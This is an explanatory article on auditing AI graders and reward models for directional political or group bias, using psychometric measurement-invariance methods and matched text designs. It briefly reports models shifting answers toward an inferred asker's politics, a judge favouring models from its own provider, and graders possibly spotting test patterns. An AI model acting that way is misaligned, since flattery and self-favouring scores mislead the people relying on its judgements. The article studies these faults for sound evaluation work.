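# Detecting directional bias in model-graded evaluations with measurement-invariance methods

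## What directional bias in an AI grader is, and what measurement invariance requires

In a model-graded evaluation, an AI system responds to a set of prompts, and a second AI model, the grader, scores each response using a rubric. The grader is also called a large language model (LLM) judge or LLM rater. Developers rely on graders because many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no answer key, and human markers are slow and expensive. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, call the practice the de facto standard for subjective evaluation at scale. Graders also mark texts written by people, such as student essays and social media comments.

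A grader has a directional bias if, on average, it scores texts about one target or with one valence higher than other texts of equal quality. The target is the group, person, party or country that a text is about, and the valence is the political side that the text takes. Researchers in psychometrics, the field of measurement by tests, have studied the same bias in school and employment tests since the 1960s. They call the absence of this bias measurement invariance.

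For example, an evaluator wants to know whether a language model argues equally well for both political sides, and asks it for 200 left-leaning and 200 right-leaning arguments on policy questions such as rent control and carbon taxes. A grader scores each argument from 1 to 10 on clarity, evidence, logic and treatment of objections, and the overall score is the mean of the four. Nothing in the rubric rewards either side. The grader is fictional, all figures about it are illustrative, and its bias could as easily favor the other side.

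### Bias in the evaluated model and bias in the grader

Suppose the left-leaning arguments average 7.2 and the right-leaning ones 6.7 (illustrative figures). The evaluator may be tempted to conclude that the model argues less well for the right. That is one possibility. It is also possible that the arguments are equally good and the grader takes half a point off the right-leaning ones, or that the right-leaning arguments are a full point weaker and the grader gives half a point back. If the grader's bias is a constant number of points, all of these satisfy the same sum:

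score gap = quality gap + grader bias

0.5 = 0.5 + 0 = 0 + 0.5 = 1.0 − 0.5

The scores alone cannot show whether a gap comes from the model or the grader. A gap of zero does not rule out bias either, since a biased model and a grader biased in the opposite direction can offset each other.

Published work does not always distinguish whether a grader agrees with people from whether it scores responses about different groups on the same scale. *AccessEval* (2025) measures disability bias in language models with a grader that scores responses from 1 to 10. It correlated the grader's scores with human ratings, found a rank correlation of 0.84 for the model it went on to use, and took this as support for using the grader to evaluate bias. This correlation is evidence that the grader ranks responses roughly as people do, but it does not show whether the grader scores responses about disabled people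 on the same scale as other responses. To test that, an auditor needs texts whose relative quality the auditor knows independently of the grader. The auditor can get them by changing only the target within a text, pairing equally good texts from opposite sides, or matching unpaired texts on some measure of quality.

### The definition

A grader satisfies measurement invariance if

P(Y | θ, G) = P(Y | θ)

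Here Y is the score, θ (theta) is the quality that the rubric should measure, and G is the text's target (whom it concerns) or valence (which side it takes). Psychometricians call θ a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. The vertical bar means "given". The right-hand side is the probability of each possible score for a text of quality θ, and the left-hand side is the same probability when G is also known. For the equation to hold, knowing G must make no difference to these probabilities once θ is known. If 20 per cent of left-leaning arguments of a certain quality score a 7, then 20 per cent of right-leaning arguments of that quality must too, and the same must hold for every other score and level of quality.

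The measurement-invariance condition follows Meredith's 1993 definition. *Position* (2025), a paper critical of giving AI systems tests designed for humans, restates that definition to compare people with language models. The condition fails when responses still depend on group membership after accounting for the trait that the test measures (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023, *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*). When this happens on a single item, psychometricians call it differential item functioning, or DIF.

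Measurement invariance requires more than equal averages because its definition covers the whole distribution of scores. For example, a grader might give arguments of quality 6 an average score of 6 on both sides, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 for left-leaning texts and 1.5 for right-leaning ones. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 9 per cent of the right-leaning arguments will reach 8 and practically none of the left-leaning ones will. The grader has no directional bias in the sense used here, because the averages are equal, but invariance fails, and a cutoff of 8 would select far more of the right-leaning arguments. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review, likewise counts both unequal scores and unequal prediction errors between groups as measurement bias.

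Measurement invariance has the same form as equalised odds, a criterion from fair machine learning. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define equalised odds as independence between a prediction and a protected attribute, conditional on the true outcome. Invariance becomes the simplest form of this condition if θ is replaced with a true label that has two values, say "sound argument" and "unsound argument", and the score is replaced with a pass or a fail. Sound arguments must then pass at the same rate on both sides (equal true positive rates), and unsound arguments must also pass at the same rate on both sides (equal false positive rates). Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, find an equivalent criterion in work on educational testing from 1976. They also quote a 1979 definition by Scheuneman, under which an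 item is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, whatever their group. In practice, equalised odds requires an observed label, whereas θ has to be estimated, and estimating it causes most of the difficulty in auditing a grader.

The condition can also be reversed to require that an 8 stand for the same quality whichever side the argument takes. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, call this reversed requirement sufficiency, and they call the requirement that scores be independent of group at equal ability separation. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the two are compatible only under special conditions. If the right-leaning arguments are weaker on average, more of their 8s will be too high by chance even when the grader is unbiased, so an audit for directional bias tests separation.

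*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) classifies DIF and equalised odds as notions of association, which can detect a disparity but not explain it. A grader that fails either test may be reacting to the political position itself, or to vocabulary and sources that tend to accompany it.

### Examinee, item and rater

In a school test, we compare groups of examinees, for instance boys and girls, and the items are questions. A question shows DIF if it is harder for one group than for the other at equal ability. With an AI grader, we compare groups of graded texts, and each text's score also depends on the rater.

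Researchers assign the roles differently, which causes confusion when reading across papers. Katoch and colleagues want to rank language models, so the model is their examinee. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measure how hateful social media comments are. Debelak and Ziegler discuss essay scoring and treat the raters as items, with a rater's strictness corresponding to an item's difficulty. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) examines how stable one grader is when its instructions change. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, examines how far a model's own results depend on the prompt's format.

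| Setting | What θ describes | Item | Rater | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School test | Pupil's ability | Question | None | Pupil's sex, ethnicity, etc. |
| Katoch and colleagues | Ability of the evaluated model | Prompt | LLM judge | Provider of the evaluated model |
| Sachdeva and Boudol | Hatefulness of a comment | Survey question about the comment | LLM or person | Identity group that the comment targets |
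| Debelak and Ziegler | Quality of an essay | Rater | Same as item | Subgroup of writers or essays |
| *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* | Perceived quality of a text | Variation of the grading prompt | LLM judge | None; DIF left to future work |
| *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* | Capability of a model | Task | None | Prompt configuration |
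| Audit for directional bias | Quality of the graded text | Criterion or scoring occasion | Grader | Target or valence |

The closest classical concept is differential rater functioning (DRF), in which a rater is stricter or more lenient towards some groups than others. It fits because the group is a property of the text and the suspected fault is in the rater. Traditionally, the concern was that an examiner might mark down one group of pupils. Sachdeva and Boudol applied the idea to nine language models that answered ten survey questions about each of 5,990 comments. They used a rater model, which places raters and comments on a common scale, to estimate how far each language model's threshold for reporting hatefulness shifted for each of 14 target groups. Of the 126 shifts, 82 were statistically significant. All nine language models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the comments'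 human-derived scores predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. These shifts are measured relative to human judgement, so they could also reflect leniency or strictness among the human raters.

The group can be political or demographic, but it can also be the set of models from one provider. Katoch and colleagues analysed MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, and estimated that GPT-4 as a judge favoured models from its own provider by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies a model's odds of winning a comparison by about 1.5. They call this a direct violation of measurement invariance, though they give no confidence interval for the estimate.

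### Impact, severity, inconsistency and cancellation

Several other patterns resemble or conceal directional bias. The table below gives one illustrative case of each for the grader of policy arguments. It expresses quality on the rubric's scale, so a perfectly calibrated grader's average score for arguments of a given quality would equal that quality.

| Case | Quality, left / right | Mean score, left / right | Further detail |
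|---|---|---|---|
| Directional bias | 6.0 / 6.0 | 6.0 / 5.5 | |
| Impact | 6.0 / 5.5 | 6.0 / 5.5 | |
| General severity | 6.0 / 6.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 | |
| Random inconsistency | 6.0 / 6.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | Repeated scores for one text vary between 5 and 7 |
| Bias that cancels across criteria | 6.0 / 6.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | Evidence 6.4 / 5.6; treatment of objections 5.6 / 6.4 |

Impact is a difference in average scores that reflects a real difference in quality. In the table, it produces the same scores as directional bias. Briggs gives a classroom example in *Differential Item Functioning*. If 62 per cent of boys and 48 per cent of girls answer a question correctly, we cannot tell from the gap alone whether the question is biased. An audit therefore should not require equal average scores for both sides. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity, the corresponding rule in machine learning, because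 it can rule out even a perfectly accurate predictor.

Severity is how high a rater's threshold is for giving the next higher score on the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates it for LLM graders separately from text quality and the difficulty of each rubric dimension. A grader that takes a point off every text is severe but treats left and right equally. Severity creates a false difference between the sides only if different graders mark different texts, for instance if a lenient grader receives most of the left-leaning arguments. Directional bias is severity that changes with the group. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) observes that rater models typically give each rater a single severity for all subjects, which may be unrealistic when raters are biased in this way.

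Random inconsistency is the scatter in a grader's scores for texts of the same quality, and it averages out over many texts. If all 400 arguments have quality 6 and the scores scatter with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.1. With 2,000 arguments per side, the standard error falls to about 0.03. A directional bias of half a point stays at half a point however many texts the grader marks, so a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. Katoch and colleagues make this criticism of the habit of adding more comparisons to leaderboards.

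Cancellation is harder to notice because the overall score looks sound. In the table, the grader marks right-leaning arguments down on evidence and up by the same amount on treatment of objections. Briggs warns that biases on single items can offset or reinforce each other. The cancellation also depends on how the criteria are weighted. If the evaluator doubles the weight on evidence, an unintended gap appears, with left-leaning arguments averaging 6.08 and right-leaning ones 5.92.

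### Uniform and non-uniform bias

So far the penalty has been the same for weak and strong texts, but it can vary with quality. Suppose we plot mean score against quality, with one curve for left-leaning texts and one for right-leaning texts. In an illustrative case of uniform DIF, the right-leaning curve lies half a point below the left-leaning one at every level of quality (2.5 against 3, 5.5 against 6, and 8.5 against 9), so a single number describes the bias.

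In non-uniform DIF, the gap between the curves changes with quality. Suppose both sides score 3 at quality 3, but right-leaning arguments score 5.5 against 6 for left-leaning ones at quality 6, and 8 against 9 at quality 9. An auditor who tested the grader only on weak texts would miss this bias.

The curves can also cross. For example, a grader might score right-leaning arguments half a point higher than left-leaning arguments of the same quality at quality 3, the same at 6, and half a point lower at 9. The average difference is zero in a pool with equal numbers of texts at these three levels, but in a pool of strong texts, such as the output of a capable model, the same grader is clearly biased against the right. Briggs reserves the term "non-uniform" for crossing curves, but his regression test for it, an interaction between group and ability, also detects curves that separate without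 crossing. The wider sense, which includes both cases, is the useful one here.

Whether a bias counts as uniform depends partly on the scale of measurement. For questions with right and wrong answers, Chen and colleagues model DIF as a constant ratio between the two groups' odds of success at equal ability. Briggs plots uniform DIF with curves whose odds differ by a factor of 2.6 at every ability level. At average ability, one group has a 50 per cent chance of success and the other 28 per cent, a gap of 22 percentage points. Two units further up the ability scale, the chances are 92 and 81 per cent, a gap of 11 points. The effect of a bias can also shrink near the limits of a 1-to-10 scale, because a grader can't give an argument that already deserves a 1 any lower score.

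### Agreement is not invariance

Evaluators usually validate a grader by comparing its scores with human scores, but this can miss a directional bias. In an invented example, human markers read a weak, a middling and a strong argument from each side and give 3, 6 and 9 on both sides. The grader gives the left-leaning arguments 3, 6 and 9 and the right-leaning ones 2, 5 and 8. Its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores, which most evaluators would welcome. But it scored every right-leaning argument one point lower than the human markers did, and with a pass mark of 6, the middling right-leaning argument fails while the equally good left-leaning one passes.

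The arithmetic is general. If half the texts belong to each side, both sides have the same spread of quality, and the grader's only error is a constant penalty d for one side, then the correlation is

r = σ / √(σ² + d²/4)

where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. In the example σ is about 2.45. For the correlation to fall as low as 0.90, the penalty would have to reach about 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. The correlation of 0.84 in *AccessEval* is therefore compatible with a large penalty for one group of responses, and equally compatible with none.

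Agreement measures that are sensitive to the level of scores, and not only to their order, are somewhat better in principle at detecting directional bias, but they can still miss it. Yandi (2026), in *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring*, simulated 216 conditions and, in half of them, shifted one group's AI scores by 0.30 standard deviations of true ability. The shift raised the odds of passing the usual cut-offs by roughly a tenth for two standard agreement measures, the intraclass correlation and the quadratic weighted kappa.

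Real graders show the same combination. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. On average, the judge gave work produced with GPT models 3.85 where the humans gave 3.52, and work produced with Claude models 3.56 where the humans gave 3.40. Leniency common to both families is a matter of severity. But the judge's scores exceeded the humans' by 0.17 points more for GPT work than for Claude work, and that difference bears on invariance. Whether it is more than chance depends on the number and spread of the submissions. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, nine models showed target-specific shifts, yet their ranking of comments correlated at 0.916 with the human ranking.

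Another problem with using human scores as a standard is that the human markers may share the grader's bias. If the markers in the invented case had also taken a point off right-leaning arguments, they would have agreed with the grader perfectly, and the comparison would not have revealed the bias.

Agreement between graders is even weaker evidence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) studied juries of repeated votes from one model. On LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, the votes' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the standard formula for correlated observations, five votes with an error correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. These figures concern errors in general, not political ones, but a jury whose members make the same mistakes will also agree about a mistake that favours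 one side. If every grader applies the same penalty, comparing them will not reveal it, and an auditor can find it only with an anchor, a text or item free of the bias.

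## Choosing the comparison and building matched texts

Scores alone cannot separate a grader's bias from a real difference in quality, so the auditor has to compare texts where that difference is zero, or at least known. There are three ways to do this. In a label swap, the auditor keeps the text and changes only a name, party or country attached to it. In a mirrored pair, two texts argue opposite sides of one question in the same way. With matched natural texts, the auditor compares texts that people or models wrote for other purposes and that do equally well on an outside measure of quality.

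| Comparison | Example | Why quality should be equal | Bias it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label swap | One argument for rent control, signed by a Democrat or by a Republican | The text is the same | Bias against the content |
| Mirrored pair | An argument for rent control and one against it, built on the same plan | The auditor wrote them that way and people checked them | Bias that the checkers share |
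| Matched natural texts | Left- and right-leaning essays with the same expert mark | The outside measure puts them level | Bias that the outside measure shares |

### Label swaps

For at least fifty years, social scientists have used label swaps to study discrimination in hiring and housing, sending out applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, applied the method to language models that rated candidates for teaching jobs in Texas. The researchers made eight versions of each of 801 real applications, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The models, which are now several generations old, generally rated the female and minority versions moderately higher.

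The ratings of the real applicants could not show whether GPT-3.5 was biased, because qualifications may have differed between groups. The direction of the gap also depended on the cutoff. GPT-3.5 gave the top rating more often to Black and Hispanic applicants, but gave a rating of at least 4 out of 5 more often to white applicants. The label swap holds qualifications constant by showing the same application under every name.

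The method assumes that the label should not affect the score. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed details such as the defendant's sex or occupation in Chinese criminal cases and asked models to sentence the defendant. They left out crimes for which the law makes the changed detail relevant, such as bribery when the detail was occupation. The assumption is usually safe for policy arguments, since an author's party does not change the logic of the argument.

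A label's effect can also vary with the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, each under ten descriptions of its source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 percentage points compared with giving no source, and by about 24 points on politics and international relations. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85 per cent when the source was "a person" and 0 when it was "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, the same label raised the model's agreement by about 1 point.

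So part of this effect comes from a mismatch between the author and the opinion, not from a general penalty on Chinese authors. An auditor who adds party labels to policy arguments should therefore pair each label with both the left-leaning and the right-leaning text. If the Republican label lowers the score by half a point on both texts, the grader penalises the party. If it lowers the score by a point on the left-leaning text and has no effect on the other, the grader is reacting to an unexpected combination. The label should also clearly describe the author of the text, since a grader could take it as a clue about the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models' answers shifted to the right when the person asking was described as a conservative Republican.

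The main weakness of label swaps is that they miss bias against content. If a grader takes half a point off every right-leaning argument, whoever signs it, both versions lose half a point and the swap shows no difference. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deleted applicants' names before rating them would pass their test but could still penalise a group through other details. When they removed names and pronouns, the gaps between real groups of applicants changed little, and language models could still infer race and gender accurately. *Poli-Bias* (2026) ran a similar check on a grader of responses about international conflicts and found that masking the countries' identities had only a minor effect on scores. This is good evidence that the names were not driving the scores, but the events described could still have influenced them.

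### Mirrored pairs

A mirrored pair can reveal bias against content because its two texts differ in content. For example, one text argues for keeping rent control and the other for ending it, with the same structure, tone and amount of evidence, and neither carries a party label. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness starts from mirrored prompts of this kind.

This design requires a stronger assumption, that the two sides can be argued equally well and are argued equally well in these texts. Each pair need not be exactly equal. If the left-leaning text is slightly better in some pairs and the right-leaning one in others, the differences average out and only add noise. The audit gives a misleading result when the same side is consistently better. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader is unbiased but the right-leaning texts are 0.3 points weaker on average. The audit will show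 a bias of 0.3 points against the right, however many pairs it uses.

The writer can cause such an imbalance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had models argue both for and against their own prior beliefs, and an LLM judge rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The models may have written better when arguing against their beliefs, or the judge may have favoured those positions, but we can't tell which from the scores. It helps to use several writers, including people, have each write both texts in a pair, and check whether the gap changes with the writer.

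### Matched natural texts

Natural texts contain the vocabulary, sources and habits of argument typical of each side, which constructed pairs tend to remove. An auditor who uses natural texts needs a measure of quality that does not come from the grader, such as expert marks or a count of factual errors. For example, Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hateful comments compared language models with scores derived from human ratings.

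Hu and colleagues used sentences passed by real courts, and they give a hypothetical case that shows why the direction of an error matters. In that case, courts sentence both men and women to 150 months, while a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is wrong by 50 months for both groups, so comparing accuracy shows no difference, even though it predicts sentences twice as long for women.

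This comparison assumes that the outside measure is unbiased and covers everything the rubric rewards. Courts, for example, may treat men and women differently for the same conduct, and expert markers may have political preferences. Both sides must also have texts at each level of quality, because if all the best essays come from one side, there is nothing to compare them with. Random error in the measure can also make an unbiased grader look biased when the two sides differ in average quality, even if the measure favours neither side.

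Running more than one comparison is often worthwhile. If label swaps show no effect but mirrored pairs show a gap of half a point, either the grader is reacting to content or the pairs are unequal. A similar gap among matched natural texts would make unequal pairs a less likely explanation.

### When the evidence favours one side

The most serious objection to mirrored pairs is that on some questions the evidence favours one side. A good grader should then score that side higher for evidence, and an audit that demands equal scores would penalise accurate grading. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets out expert standards for neutral responses, counts false equivalence between well-supported and poorly supported claims as a failure of neutrality. Similarly, *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which language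 models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. Whether those ratings are biased depends on how accurate the outlets are.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that political neutrality is not well defined, so neither is political bias, understood as a deviation from it. This objection is less damaging to an audit of a grader than to an audit of a model's opinions. The grader's auditor has to judge whether two texts meet the rubric equally well, which is a much narrower judgement than deciding what a neutral position on rent control would be. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) likewise argues that absolute neutrality is impossible, but that approximations are still worth pursuing.

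One of three replies to the objection about evidence is to compare only criteria that do not depend on truth. An argument can be clear and can answer an objection even if its conclusion is wrong. In our example, the auditor would compare the scores for clarity and treatment of objections and report the evidence score separately. This comparison omits the criterion on which political bias may be most likely, but it still detects a grader that lowers the clarity score because of an argument's conclusion, which is a fault even when the conclusion is false.

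Another option is to use disputes about values, such as whether voting should be compulsory. Facts are relevant to these disputes but do not settle them, so there is less reason to expect one side to deserve a higher score. The result then applies only to disputes of this kind, and a grader that treats both sides of compulsory voting alike could still be biased about carbon taxes.

The auditor can also put the evidence in the text and instruct the grader to take it as given. This depends on models following supplied evidence even when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked three models to explain parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, using a passage supplied with the question. In one condition, they replaced the passage with the position of the ideologically most distant opposing party. In the German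 results, the models' overall scores stayed within 1 percentage point of the normal 97 per cent. With vague passages, the scores fell to 85 per cent. This suggests that models mostly follow the evidence they receive if it is clear. But these models were answering questions, and a grader whose rubric covers evidence might still mark down a statistic it has reason to doubt. Using an invented city with invented statistics makes that less likely, but it also makes the text less realistic.

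A value dispute with supplied evidence seems the safest choice for the main estimate. When the facts themselves are disputed, a gap in evidence scores measures bias only if the auditor has an independent standard for the strength of the evidence.

### Writing the pairs

The auditor starts with a template that has a place for everything the rubric rewards. For the grader of policy arguments, the template has places for a position, a piece of evidence, an objection and a reply. The following invented pair uses this template.

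| Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|
| The city should keep its rent cap. In a city survey, 61 per cent of tenants said the cap had helped them stay in their homes. Critics reply that a cap discourages new building. That cost is real, but the security of people who already live here should come first. | The city should end its rent cap. In a city survey, 61 per cent of landlords said the cap had led them to delay their repairs. Critics reply that ending it would raise rents. That cost is real, but the freedom of owners to set a price should come first. |

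Both texts are 50 words long. Each includes the same percentage from a group with an interest in the outcome, acknowledges a real drawback, and ranks one value above another. Some readers may still sympathise more with tenants than with landlords, and we can't tell from the template whether that makes one argument seem better. The next pair fails even though it looks at least as symmetrical.

| Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
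|---|---|
| The country should adopt a carbon tax. Burning fossil fuels warms the climate, so people who burn them should pay for the damage. | The country should reject a carbon tax. Burning fossil fuels does not warm the climate, so people who burn them should pay nothing. |

The texts match in length and sentence by sentence, but the right-leaning argument has a false premise, so it deserves a lower score for evidence. The error could just as easily be on the other side, as in an argument for rent control that claims no rent cap has ever reduced building. The auditor could repair the pair by basing both arguments on the premise that fossil fuels warm the climate and having them differ on whether the benefits of a tax justify its cost to poorer households.

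In a label swap, the auditor also has to change or remove everything else in the text that reveals the label. Gaebler and colleagues replaced names, titles, pronouns and colleges, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband or wife. They then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90 per cent of the answers matched the intended identity. Without this check, a finding of no bias could mean only that the models had not detected the label. For mirrored pairs, the equivalent check is to ask readers which side each text takes. If the grader normally scores one text at a time, the auditor should submit each version in a separate query, as Hu and colleagues did, so that the grader cannot compare the two. The auditor should also vary the template's wording, because a grader may recognise a repeated pattern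 as a test.

Length and style need separate attention. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. They found that biases related to length persist, and they found a new bias towards the styles of particular language models. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which automated essay scorers picked up demographic cues from writing style alone. If the right-leaning texts are longer, or if a different model wrote them, a length or style bias will look like political bias.

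The auditor should therefore match word count, formatting, reading level and the amount of hedging. Peters and colleagues did something similar with real party statements. They had a language model rewrite each one in the third person and at a similar length, with the position first and a placeholder for the party's name, while keeping the party's rhetoric. To find features to match, an auditor could use an automated search like the one in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), where a language model proposes candidate biases to test. However, texts that all share one style will not reveal whether a grader penalises the way one side usually writes, so the auditor needs natural texts as well.

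### Checking the pairs with people

People who do not know the purpose of the audit should then compare the two texts on each criterion. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study design that would suit this. In the study, 310 online workers each judged ten pairs of arguments from a pool of 50 pairs about banning single-use plastics. Every pair appeared in both orders. Each worker also saw two pairs in which one argument had been deliberately degraded, and 292 of the 310 chose the better argument both times.

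For political texts, the auditor should recruit equal numbers of raters from each side and record their answers separately. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral response as one that gets the highest equal approval from both groups, and the same idea works for pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that left-leaning raters prefer the left-leaning text and right-leaning raters prefer the right-leaning text, each by 0.6 points. The preferences cancel out, and the auditor can keep the pair. If the preferences are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the left-leaning text is ahead by 0.4 points on average and the pair needs rewriting. Giving the two groups equal weight is a convention, since one group may be more partisan than the other.

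With only a few raters, a real gap of half a point could easily go unnoticed, so failing to find a difference does not show that the texts are equal. The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap is tolerable and use an equivalence test to show that the real gap is smaller.

### Placebo pairs and planted differences

A placebo pair differs only in something irrelevant, so any bias the audit finds across a set of such pairs is a false positive. The simplest placebo is the same text graded twice. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025) used it in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, a study of 5,875 school essays. GPT-4o scored each essay twice, then scored versions with added spelling errors or Spanish words. Its instructions were to ignore language errors.

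Their results show that without this baseline, an auditor can get the direction of the effect wrong. The researchers sorted the essays into quarters by their first score. In the lowest quarter, unchanged essays scored higher on average the second time. This is regression to the mean: some essays were in that quarter because their first score happened to be too low, so their second score tended to be higher. In that quarter, the versions with Spanish words also scored higher than the originals had at first, so an auditor who compared them with the first score alone would conclude that Spanish words helped weak essays. But these versions gained less than the unchanged essays, so the Spanish words slightly lowered the scores.

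The placebo should resemble the real comparison. For a label swap, the auditor can change an irrelevant detail, such as the month of a survey. For mirrored pairs, two left-leaning texts from the same template are better, because rewriting a text changes its score somewhat even when its political side stays the same. If a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gives false alarms in 15 per cent of placebo sets, the auditor has underestimated the noise.

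Auditors can plant differences between matched texts to check for the opposite failure, in which the audit misses a real effect. To plant a difference in quality, for example, an auditor might take 50 pairs and delete the reply to the objection from the left-leaning text in half of them and from the right-leaning text in the other half. The score for treatment of objections should fall by about the same amount on both sides. If it does not fall at all, the grader is not applying that criterion, and equal scores on it are little evidence that the grader is unbiased.

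An auditor can also test the audit by planting a known bias. Subtracting half a point from every right-leaning score should move the estimated bias by half a point, which checks the calculation but not the grader. A more demanding test is to change the grader itself. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, fine-tuned a small language model to favour ten words associated with authority, then compared several measures of a model's values by how well each recovered those words. An auditor could similarly instruct a copy of the grader to favour one side and see whether the audit detects it.

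### TwinViews

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) introduced TwinViews-13k, an early large set of mirrored political texts built to test reward models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic, with instructions to keep style and length as similar as possible. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement that lacked a political position or took the wrong one. A small language model then gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal and the right-leaning ones an average probability of 0.65 of being conservative, so the right-leaning statements were less distinct.

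Some of the pairs are closely matched opposites. In one, the first statement calls for more business regulation to protect consumers and the environment, and the second calls for less regulation to promote innovation and growth. Other pairs are matched less closely. In a pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement predicts that investment will create jobs and the right-leaning one objects to government subsidies, so a reader could accept both. The statements also contain little or no argument, so they can show which positions a reward model favours, but not whether it gives equally good arguments the same score.

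All three existing reward models tested gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. In a regression across these models, a right-leaning position had a main effect of −0.516 on the reward (standard error 0.139). The regression also estimated an adjustment for each topic. The adjustment for taxation was +0.641, which leaves right-leaning statements with a net advantage of 0.125. Taxation is the only one of the 15 listed topics on which they have an advantage. For climate change, the net effect is −1.371. The published standard errors do not show whether the net advantage on taxation differs from zero, but an audit that used only tax questions would have missed the overall lean.

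The researchers also trained new reward models on four sets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the new models favoured the left-leaning statements. It is hard to see how science questions and everyday facts could teach a model that a view on labour unions is true, so this result does not clearly support the objection that the evidence favours one side.

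Another possible explanation is style. If words such as "not" were more common both in false statements and in right-leaning ones, a model could learn to penalise those words. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on sequences of up to three words from each dataset. The classifier showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, but its results had no clear relationship to the reward models' results on the other three datasets. Short word sequences therefore explain little of the lean, but they do not capture tone or sentence structure. The check also covers only the newly trained models, not the three existing ones.

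### Later studies of reward models

Later studies suggest that the direction of the lean depends on how one measures it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with 60 demographic groups' answers to American opinion surveys. The models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, which would be unexpected if the models had a general left lean. Two of the seven, UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, come from the same families as models in the TwinViews study.

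Such leanings may come from the language model underlying a reward model. Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. When two reward models from one developer, trained on the same human preferences, scored answers for "the greatest thing ever", one gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom" and the other to variations of "Love". These are values, not party positions, but an audit of one reward model may not hold for another trained on the same preference data.

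Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, evaluated 27 reward models and used templates in which only a pronoun changed. On a separate dataset of stereotypes, leading models preferred the anti-stereotypical text for race and religion but the stereotypical text for gender and profession, and the average was near zero. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on the standard benchmark tended to be slightly worse at avoiding gender stereotypes (a correlation of −0.37).

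They also found faults in their own test of everyday moral judgement. They had built its pairs from neighbouring rows of a dataset, and about half of these pairs joined unrelated texts. The prompt also did not state the question. The highest-ranked of the five models they studied in depth scored 48 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. With proper pairs and a clear prompt, it scored 99.6 per cent.

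None of these later studies repeats the left-right comparison, so the TwinViews figures describe reward models from around 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones.

### A false effect from truncated texts

Faulty texts can also create a bias that no statistical check reveals. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) reports a case from a study in which graders chose between a correct answer and a false one. One grader, GLM, chose correctly 96 per cent of the time in English but only 64 per cent in Turkish. The study concerned languages, but the same thing could happen to one side of a political audit.

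The 32-point gap looked reliable because it appeared with 50 items and again with 500, and it seemed to fit what was known about the model's training data. When a different model wrote the Turkish answers, GLM's accuracy rose from 61 to 100 per cent, which seemed to show an interaction between the grader and the writer.

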